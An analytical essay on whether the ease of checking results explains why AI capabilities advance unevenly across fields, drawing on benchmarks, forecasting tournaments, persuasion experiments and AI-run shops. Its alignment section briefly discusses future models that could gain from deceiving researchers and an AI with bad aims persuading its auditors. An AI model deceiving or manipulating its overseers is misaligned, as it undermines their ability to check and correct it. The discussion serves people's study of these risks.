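According to a reply to Greenblatt, another reason his agents did so well on huge software projects is that a large team could have done them too, even if its members knew little about the whole. To reproduce an existing program, a worker can pick one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix the fault and rerun the tests. If a project needs 1,000 such fixes at half a day each, one person would take about two years, but would never need to understand more than half a day's work at a time. The reply suggests that,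 by this measure, the agents' time horizon on these projects may be a few days or a week, not months.

This explanation predicts poor results on work that is easy to score but hard to divide. Greenblatt's research task fits, since his agents had a reliable score to improve but made only days' worth of progress. He broadly accepted the point and added that the software he uses to run agents mostly divides up tasks. He also thought AI might become unusually good at working this way, because models can leave notes for one another and absorb a written project quickly.

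However, splitting up software depends on checks. Tests let a newcomer change one part of a program without understanding the rest. Without tests, someone who knows the whole program has to review every change.

### Knowledge that the model doesn't have

An experienced employee knows why the last plan failed and whose approval matters, but a model usually has only the information its user supplies. If missing context is the obstacle, giving the model the right document should improve its work at once, without further training or any change in the scoring.

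The test with invented professional rules, described in the section on training theory, comes close to isolating the effect of missing knowledge. A program could score the work with or without the document containing the rules, but Claude never succeeded without it. The test exaggerates the effect, because its designers made the rules impossible to guess. It also covers only written knowledge. An organisation's unwritten knowledge is harder to supply, and so harder to test.

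### Perception, movement and Moravec's paradox

AI capabilities were uneven long before language models were trained with RL. Morris and colleagues trace the observation to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noted in 1988 that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation, while basic perception took a great deal. This is known as *Moravec's paradox*. He attributed it to evolution, which refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years until they felt effortless to people, while abstract reasoning is recent and still feels hard.

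On this view, AI should lag at skills that evolved long ago, whether or not anyone can check the results. Object recognition is one of those skills, yet models exceed the human baseline on ImageNet, a standard test of it, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Those models learned from large collections of labelled pictures, so data and automatic scoring were enough to overcome whatever advantage evolution had given people.

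Progress on movement has been slower. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in one simulated test but only 12% of real household tasks. Homes are less predictable than simulations. They are also harder to practise in, because a developer can reset a simulated kitchen instantly and run thousands of copies, while somebody has to tidy a real one after each attempt. Karpathy's version of the thesis already covers this second difficulty. AI can still do some physical tasks in the real world. Waymo's driverless cars now make about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, although people can take over remotely when necessary.

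### The human yardstick

Morris and colleagues measure jaggedness relative to people and call it "inherently anthropocentric". By their measure, a model that was equally far below people at everything would not be jagged at all.

The result therefore depends on which people serve as the baseline. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from students who sat a selective competition and scored 6.24 out of 15 on average. Most adults would score far lower, so comparing Gemini 3 Pro with them would make its lead in mathematics, and therefore its unevenness, look much larger. The scale also has a ceiling, because a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the students' average. Gemini 3 Pro was already at 2.29, so its measured lead in mathematics could barely grow. Further progress on visual puzzles would therefore make the model look less uneven even if its mathematical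 ability were improving quickly.

This is a good reason not to assume that every surprising failure has a special cause. But it doesn't explain why models improve faster at some tasks than at others, or why two models differ on the same task, since the human baseline is the same for both models.

### Reading and drawing clocks

Clock reading is easy to verify, because an analogue clock shows one right answer and a program can draw any number of clocks with known times. Yet The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model scored only 13.3% on the ClockBench test in September 2025. By March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, according to Stanford HAI, compared with about 90% for people. When models were wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, while people's was three minutes.

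A shortage of checks or data can't easily explain why models have struggled to read clocks, but low priority can, since few customers would pay for that ability. GPT-5.2 had scored 15%. The large improvement within two version numbers would make sense if OpenAI had begun to train on images of clocks, though it may have improved vision in general.

Perception also seems to be part of the problem. Stanford HAI describes a study in which models trained on 5,000 synthetic clocks improved on familiar styles but not on photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands. Training in reasoning didn't help much either. In ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL scored 14.4% and the plain version 39.4%. GPT-5 showed the same pattern, although GPT-5.4 later set the benchmark's record while reasoning at length.

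Drawing clocks is an even sharper test. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four image generators that can produce photorealistic clocks. Fewer than 1% of the pictures had both hands within 6 degrees (one minute on the minute hand) of the requested time. Many showed the conventional 10:10. The generators were good at realism, which has no single correct answer, but very bad at showing the right time, which anyone can check. Being easy to check didn't help here because the generators had learned by imitating pictures and their developers had never scored them on the time.

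Güzelant and colleagues then trained one generator on about 10,000 clock pictures. They checked the results with two leading models and a small network built only to read clocks. The table gives the share of clocks that each one classified as correct.

| How the generator received the time | GPT-5.6 | Claude Opus 5 | Clock-reading network |
|---|---|---|---|
| In words, no extra training | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
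| In words, after extra training | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| As angles, after extra training (quarter-hours) | 71.8% | 63.1% | 77.7% |
| As angles, after extra training (other times) | 50.7% | 46.7% | 77.6% |

The extra pictures did not help until the generator also received the positions of the hands as angles, a better way to represent the time.

The bottom row also bears on how well models read clocks. The specialist network rated the pictures equally accurate at all times of day, but GPT-5.6's figure was 21 points lower for the less usual times. If the network is right, GPT-5.6 misread at least a third of the correctly drawn clocks in that row. This evidence is indirect and predates GPT-6, but it suggests that clock reading was still a weakness in the second half of 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, from June, similarly concluded that the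 best models could solve many picture problems that earlier models could not, but still reasoned about geometry like young children.

A task can also be easy for developers to check but hard for the model itself to check. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four companies' models could tell which way the symbols on eye charts point. In fast mode, GPT read 97.0% of the symbols correctly and Gemini 43.0%. Gemini was 96% consistent when it repeated the task, so looking again would have exposed few of its mistakes. Since both models did the same task, checkability can't explain the 54-point gap between them.

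### Using a computer

OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks METR studied, has used a program to score attempts from the start. The best early model completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%, according to Steel.dev, a site that tracks agent benchmarks. In 2025, METR still found computer use far behind other checkable work.

It has since caught up on that test. In August 2026 Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) put the best agent at 90.2% and Claude Fable 5, with no special additions, at 86.0%. These scores come from a revised version of the test, so the comparison with the original human score is approximate. The check did not change much over this period, so it can't explain the timing of the improvement. Better perception probably helped. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen, OpenAI reports 76.9% for GPT-5.6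 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The laboratories also came to see computer-using agents as a product.

Longer tasks remain difficult. According to Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, tasks in the newer test take people a median of 1.6 hours, and a program checks about 27 points in each. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 passed 66.9% of the points but completed only 32.0% of the tasks, so it passed about half of the points on the tasks it didn't complete. Allowing more steps doesn't necessarily help, since GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. The agent can't run the program that scores it, so it may not detect its mistakes. This is the middle level in Greenblatt's hierarchy, where developers have a check and the agent doesn't.

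Computer use is therefore a poor counterexample to the thesis as a whole, but it does refute the simple version, that an automatic score is enough to bring early progress.

### Conversation

Conversation and explanation have no answer key, yet models became good at both before RLVR was common. The web contains an enormous amount of each, and the laboratories were selling chatbots, so the available data and commercial priorities would both lead us to expect this. People can also judge a reply in seconds, which makes conversation much easier to score than a business strategy. The early success of chatbots therefore counts against the claim that progress depends on answer keys, but counts less against Wei's broader claim that it depends on how easily results can be verified.

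The current pace of improvement in conversation is less clear. On Arena, where users compare two anonymous models' replies and vote for the better one, Stanford HAI gives OpenAI's best model of early 2023 a score of 1,322 and Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March 2026, a score of 1,503. On this chess-style scale, users should prefer the newer model about 74% of the time. This gain is substantial, but it can't be converted into a rate comparable with progress in mathematics. Voters may miss improvements that experts would notice, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that high scores partly reflect adaptation to Arena itself. The four leading companies were within 25 points of one another, so none had pulled far ahead.

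### Which explanations compete with checkability

Pretraining data, perception and missing context are real alternatives to verifiability as explanations for uneven capabilities. The chess, clock and invented-rule cases show that each can make a model better or worse at a task without any change in how answers are checked. Measuring models against humans affects how uneven progress looks, but does not cause progress.

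Other explanations for uneven capabilities also depend largely on how easily results can be checked. Software can be safely divided into parts because tests catch mistakes. AI learns physical work slowly, partly because each attempt is slow and expensive to repeat. Laboratories' priorities also depend partly on checkability, because a company that can measure progress knows what its spending achieves.

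This makes it hard to express checkability's share of the gap as a single percentage. Suppose a good check lets a model learn four times as much from each dollar of training in mathematics as in business strategy, and a laboratory also spends five times as much on mathematics. If returns don't diminish, mathematics improves 20 times as fast. Checkability explains that whole gap if the laboratory spends more because it can measure the results, but only the fourfold part if it spends more because customers want mathematics.

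Laboratories neglected computer use and clock reading even though they could easily have measured progress on both, which shows that their priorities don't depend only on how easy a task is to check. Heavy investment in work that is hard to measure is more recent. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional work. The model scored 40.9% on OpenAI's internal data-science tasks, compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 50.0% on internal design tasks, compared with 47.4%. The thesis predicts a larger gain in data science, where work is easier to check, but OpenAI doesn't say how much training went into each area.

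## Which domains the thesis favours, and how its forecasts have fared

If checkability sets the pace of AI progress, we should be able to predict how fast AI will improve in a field from how that field checks its work. The table gives such predictions for eight fields. The ratings are rough, and most fields need two because a simulation or laboratory test gives results faster than the real world does.

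| Field | Wait for feedback | Cost of a check | Reliability | Freedom to retry | Predicted pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Minutes | Low | High once an attack works | Almost unlimited | Very fast |
| Chip design | Hours to days in simulation, months for a finished chip | Low, then very high | High for what the simulator measures | Wide, then narrow | Fast in simulation, slower for whole chips |
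| Persuasion | Minutes for an opinion, months for a lasting one | A listener's time | Moderate | Wide, with new listeners | Fairly fast |
| Forecasting | Weeks to years | Low | Certain answers, but noisy scores | No reruns, but many questions at once | Moderate |
| Legal work | Hours for an expert's review, years for a ruling | High | Moderate | Wide on paper, narrow in court | Moderate |
| Robotics | Seconds to minutes | Low in simulation, high in a home | High for simple tasks | Wide, then narrow | Fast in simulation, slow in homes |
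| Drug development | Days in the laboratory, years in trials | High, then enormous | High in large trials | Narrow | Fast for candidate molecules, slow for medicines |
| Company strategy | Months to years | Very high | Low | Almost none | Slow |

The ratings cover only feedback, not how much data a field has or how much the laboratories want to be good at it.

### Six of the fields

Finding software flaws comes closest to the ideal, because a working attack proves within minutes that a flaw is real. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first weeks of searching important systems, and that defenders now struggle more to fix flaws than to find them. Checkability probably explains only part of this success. Greenblatt, whose agents also did well at this work, wrote for Redwood Research that their success came partly from the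 models' extensive specialist knowledge.

Legal work is lower in the table but has still progressed quickly. Todd reports that on a test of realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. The all-or-nothing scoring can hide earlier progress, so the real improvement was probably less sudden. Spending on AI for law also roughly tripled in 2026, according to Todd, which shows demand but not quality.

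There is much less evidence for chips and drugs. The GDPx test includes chip design, but its overall score combines 11 fields, so that score doesn't isolate chip design. Drug trials take years, so a medicine proposed by a 2026 model can't have finished them yet, and evidence on this slow half of drug development will take years to arrive. Anthropic hopes AI will make trials more productive but concedes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

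As the ratings predict, robots succeed far more often in simulation than in real homes. Anthropic thinks robotics might improve quickly once AI can improve itself. That would be surprising if the thesis is right, because real-world trials would still be slowed by the need for a person to reset the room between attempts, even with a more capable model.

The weakest results come from running a business. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July, Wiblin describes a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café that the company Andon Labs put under AI management. The café's AI manager hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for outdoor seating with a floor plan it had made up. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the café can't cook them. In two months the café took in about $10,000, and its bank balance fell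 from $18,000 to $2,000. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Many new cafés lose money under human managers too, so the pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence of poor management than the losses are. According to Wiblin, the shop's manager coped with daily operations but did almost no long-term strategic planning.

By contrast, models still fall well short of estimated human performance at running a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, a model receives $500 and a vending machine and tries to make money. The best models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 in mid-2026, while the test's designers think a good human player could pass $60,000. A program can score every decision and restart the game at will, so the shortfall can't come from a lack of feedback. Laboratories may not have trained models on anything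 similar. Some newer models also did worse because their training had made them less willing to use cutthroat tactics.

### Forecasting: certain answers that come late

A forecasting question such as "How many vehicles will Tesla deliver in the first quarter?" has a definite answer that nobody can know yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best AI systems into one team and ten professionals into another.

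For yes-or-no questions, the comparison depends on the probability $p$ that each team gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the professionals gave 80% to the right outcome and the bots gave 65%, the bots score about −21. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for each season with a professional team.

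| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −0.26 is like forecasting 79.8% where the professionals forecast 80%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

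The scores are noisy because the worse forecaster sometimes scores higher when an unlikely event happens. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80%, and one forecaster always says 80% while another always says 70%. The second scores only about 2.6 points lower per question on average, and it takes roughly 270 such questions to distinguish that difference from luck. The spring comparison had 99 questions, and its 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could still have had a real but modest advantage. The same noise would slow down training, though a developer can reduce it by using more questions.

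This case is harder for the thesis to explain than it first appears, because a company that waited three months for each batch of answers could train only four times a year, yet the gap nearly vanished within a year. Developers can avoid the wait by training models on old questions. If a model's training data ends in January, a developer can later give it news from February and immediately score its forecasts for March. This provides quick feedback only for short-range questions, since doing the same for five-year forecasts would require a model whose training data ended five years ago.

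Better tools also helped. The builder of GreeneiBot2, the best bot in the spring, says it runs several kinds of news search in parallel before it forecasts. Metaculus declines to credit any one part of the system for the bot's success. But Metaculus's own bots, which give different models the same simple prompt, all finished outside the top ten that season, although one had come first in early 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a Metaculus chart on which AI in May 2026 was approaching the accuracy of the site's crowd but was still far from that of its professionals. The near-tie came from combining ten of the best purpose-built systems.

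ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those. Part of the test uses questions from prediction markets and shows each forecaster the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than that price, and that none had demonstrably beaten it. Neither had the superforecasters.

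Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection that Metaculus asks only short-term questions is fair. Its remark that professionals beat the bots "by a large margin" in every Metaculus tournament doesn't fit the 2026 results. De Neufville, who now works with a company that builds AI forecasters, has an interest on the other side. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) withdrew a judgement de Neufville had made a year earlier, that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters.

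### Persuasion: no right answer, but a measurable result

Researchers can measure how persuasive an argument for a policy is, although no answer key can show which argument is best. They ask people how much they agree with the policy, let someone argue with them, and ask again 15 minutes later. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain that used this method to compare AI with increasingly skilled people, over 18,978 text conversations.

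The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Some returned after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

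| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

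Speed explains most of the AI's advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. The number of claims strongly predicted persuasion across both people and AI.

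The thesis predicts fairly fast progress in persuasion, and AI is clearly strong at it, but the experiments don't show that feedback produced the skill. They used unmodified general-purpose models with a prompt that had worked best in earlier experiments. Choosing a prompt by its measured results is a small-scale version of learning from a score, but the models' fluency and knowledge came from ordinary training.

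Training a model directly on opinion change would be easy to set up but would probably go wrong. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false. This reward would therefore train a model to produce a great many claims and do little to make them accurate. Measuring opinion change soon after the conversation also overstates the lasting effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on giving had disappeared after about four and a half months.

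### Forecasts with dates on them

Karpathy's reversal shows how little the thesis helps with timing. Wiblin recounts that in October 2025 Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Karpathy then published his essay on verifiability, which explains why code should improve faster than most work. In December, after new coding agents came out, he wrote of having "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He had identified the right field, but the timing still surprised him. His surprise was about programming, though, so the ten-year estimate could still hold for agents that do whole jobs in messier fields.

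A forecast from January 2026 lasted even less time. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author has since joined METR, predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The best time horizon when the forecast was made was about five hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. The blog's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* dropped the 24-hour forecast and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

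A time horizon of 12 hours in February would reach 68 hours by December if it doubled every four months, or 87 hours if it doubled every three and a half. Both are below 100 hours, so the new forecast assumed that growth would speed up a little further. METR added much longer tasks in November, and Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. This supports the revision but doesn't show that models passed 100 hours.

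Greenblatt predicted in April that by the end of 2026 agents would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas. He expected the horizon for 90% success to be only hours or days. He estimated that the 50% horizon in March was between a month and several years. At the pace of 2025, nine more months would multiply the horizon by about six, turning one month into six months and three years into 18 years. Starting from one month, the horizon would reach years only if growth accelerated. He expects that it will, because an agent that can notice and repair all its mistakes has no natural limit on the length of tasks it can complete. No public test can yet measure horizons that long, and building one would require people to spend years on each task, or a good estimate of how long they would take.

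Wiblin's own judgement of mathematics became outdated soonest. On 3 July he said he had once expected AI to bring about a renaissance in the subject, but that it hadn't happened yet. Within weeks a model had helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, and by the end of November many other famous problems had been solved.

Forecasts that missed in 2026 were mostly too cautious and mostly about checkable work, while older misses were often too bold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failed predictions were that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions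 are too few to show that narrow, checkable predictions come true and broad ones don't. The ledger also selects the most prominent predictions, and the failed one about code concerned one of the most checkable fields. The code prediction also looks more premature than mistaken, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026.

The thesis has therefore predicted the order in which fields advance better than the timing. Forecasting and law have both moved faster than their ratings suggest.

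### How much of AI research is cheap to check?

These forecasts matter most for AI research, because AI that improved AI could speed up progress everywhere else. How much it would help depends on the share of research it can take over. If AI does a share $s$ of the work $k$ times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

This is *Amdahl's law*, which engineers first used for computers. If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast, and if it does 95% of the work at that speed, 6.9 times. Even infinitely fast AI would speed up research by at most 2 times in the first case and 20 times in the second, so the share of work left to humans soon matters more than the speed of the AI.

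Greenblatt thinks most AI research can't be checked easily. He is unsure whether building RL environments can be, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is good and unclear how much harm bad ones do. He therefore expects that an AI very strong only at easily checked work would speed up AI research moderately before companies ran into the next obstacle.

Anthropic is more optimistic. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. It suggests that choosing research directions could shrink to less than 10% of the work, which would put $s$ above 90%.

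However, incremental work can be expensive to check. Scaling a model up to see what breaks is one of the most expensive checks in the industry, and an agent with poor judgement would waste a lot of computing on such runs. Anthropic's models still need much better judgement. By the company's own figures, on 127 occasions when a researcher's next step had been a strong one, they suggested something better only about 20% of the time. Even so, the two positions are closer than they look, because Greenblatt also thinks that much current progress comes from fairly uninspired research, and that very fast engineers with mediocre taste would speed it up a great deal.

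Cheap labour could also just move the shortage elsewhere. Anthropic says that human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. Wiblin thinks it is possible, but far from certain, that a shortage of computing power would then hold research back. He cites one researcher's remark that the work a machine-learning PhD did in a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon. Better tools made that work hundreds of times faster, but the field as a whole advanced no faster because the problems had become harder.

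ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, put numbers on the disagreement with a model that splits research taste in two. One part is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at full scale, which a laboratory can measure. The other is knowing whether the thing measured has any real value, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model predicts AI that outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If it improves at the hard-to-check part only a sixth as fast, the date moves to February 2029. Those rates are assumptions, so the dates are not evidence about when this will happen. But the comparison is useful, because a severe handicap in hard-to-check judgement delays the result by only 20 months. Faster progress on everything else makes up for much of it.

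Todd points to the TasteVal test as evidence that taste is improving. In the test, a model designs experiments to reach a goal, such as adapting another model to a task, and scores higher the less computing it uses. Performance began to rise faster around the start of 2026. The test measures part of the first kind of taste in ronbodkin's model. Someone has already chosen the test's goal and made progress towards it measurable.

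### Could AI improve itself without the outside world?

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research but denies that it would then quickly master everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed thinks AI that improved itself inside a data centre would keep getting better at the available tests without getting much better at the work those tests are meant to measure.

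The argument is that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work the data they would need do not exist. The internet contains a lot of code, which is the work itself, but for business or politics it mostly contains commentary. Reed compares learning from this to learning chess from commentary without ever seeing a game. Even a model that learned a thousand times more from each example would learn nothing without examples. Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, because building a simulator requires knowing what customers want, which they often reveal only when someone offers them something.

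Models came to match or beat professionals at forecasting and persuasion, which seems to count against Reed. But models can practise forecasting on past events, and persuasion in a text conversation, like programming, is done entirely in writing. Neither result shows what happens in a field without such data. The AI-run shops are a better test, and their results so far favour Reed.

A more serious objection is that people also enter new jobs without data and learn as they go. AI researchers might find a way for models to do the same, and Todd thinks the search for better learning methods is probably itself a checkable task, so it could succeed within a year. Reed replies that nobody can tell a good general learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to try it on. Developers could use a program to score how quickly a model learns unfamiliar games, but the experiments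 on small models can't show whether that speed would transfer to learning to run a company.

Reed's conclusion also depends on AI being isolated from these fields, since he agrees that it could master them by working in them and collecting the results. AI companies already sell agents to businesses, so the practical disagreement is over how fast customers will adopt them and whether they will share the results.

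### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. If its results are harder to check than those of capabilities research, automation would speed up capabilities research first, and AI systems could become too capable for the existing methods of controlling them.

Methods for making future models trustworthy are probably harder to test than methods for making models better at mathematics, which can be judged by whether scores rise. They have to work when a model is more capable than any that researchers have tested, and perhaps when it could gain from deceiving them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. On that view, good behaviour today is weak evidence that today's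 methods will keep working. Human judges are also a weak safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with bad aims could use its persuasive skill on the people who audit it, and the listeners in their study could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

Researchers can nevertheless score much alignment research. For example, they can hide a known fault in a model and see whether a method finds it. Anthropic's agents worked to raise a score in research on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and they far outdid two human researchers. Many such experiments are also small, so they cost less to repeat than a full training run. Greenblatt expected in April that agents would soon often manage many weeks of well-specified safety research, and assumed the same would hold for capability research that doesn't need heavy computing. By this reasoning, some alignment work is easier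 to automate than the most expensive capability work.

Models are improving even at more philosophical work. Todd describes a test in which models score more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety, and experts' scores serve as the benchmark. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Scoring someone else's argument is easier than having a new idea, but it is the skill a developer would want in a model used as a judge.

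This reply works for the parts of alignment that small experiments can represent, but less well for the step from the experiment to the real system. The supervision method that Claude's agents found did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and a hidden fault that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. A failed alignment method could also go unnoticed until the system had a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, whereas a failed attempt to improve a model's mathematics costs money and shows up in the next test. Anthropic acknowledges that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which way things are going.

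### What would settle it

Wiblin says that if an AI could run a shop profitably and compete with human managers, that would be a big reason to expect AI to take over whole jobs soon. He also regrets that there is no test yet of whether the gap between messy and clean tasks is growing or shrinking. Useful evidence could come from METR repeating the exercise in which its researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and from the new predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect from superforecasters in the fall of 2026.

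| Test | Result that would favour a lasting gap | Result that would favour a closing one |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run shops and cafés | Newer models make fewer silly mistakes but still lose money | They make a profit for a year without human help |
| Designing AI evaluations | METR's researchers still reject nearly all designs after several more generations of models | They adopt designs regularly |
| Forecasting | AI matches professionals over months but trails them over years | AI matches them at both, or reliably beats market prices |
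| Automated AI research | Benchmark scores speed up, but human ratings of finished work don't | Both speed up, including in fields where few businesses use AI |
| Automated alignment research | Methods keep working in small experiments and failing in large models | Methods found on small models predict how much larger ones behave |
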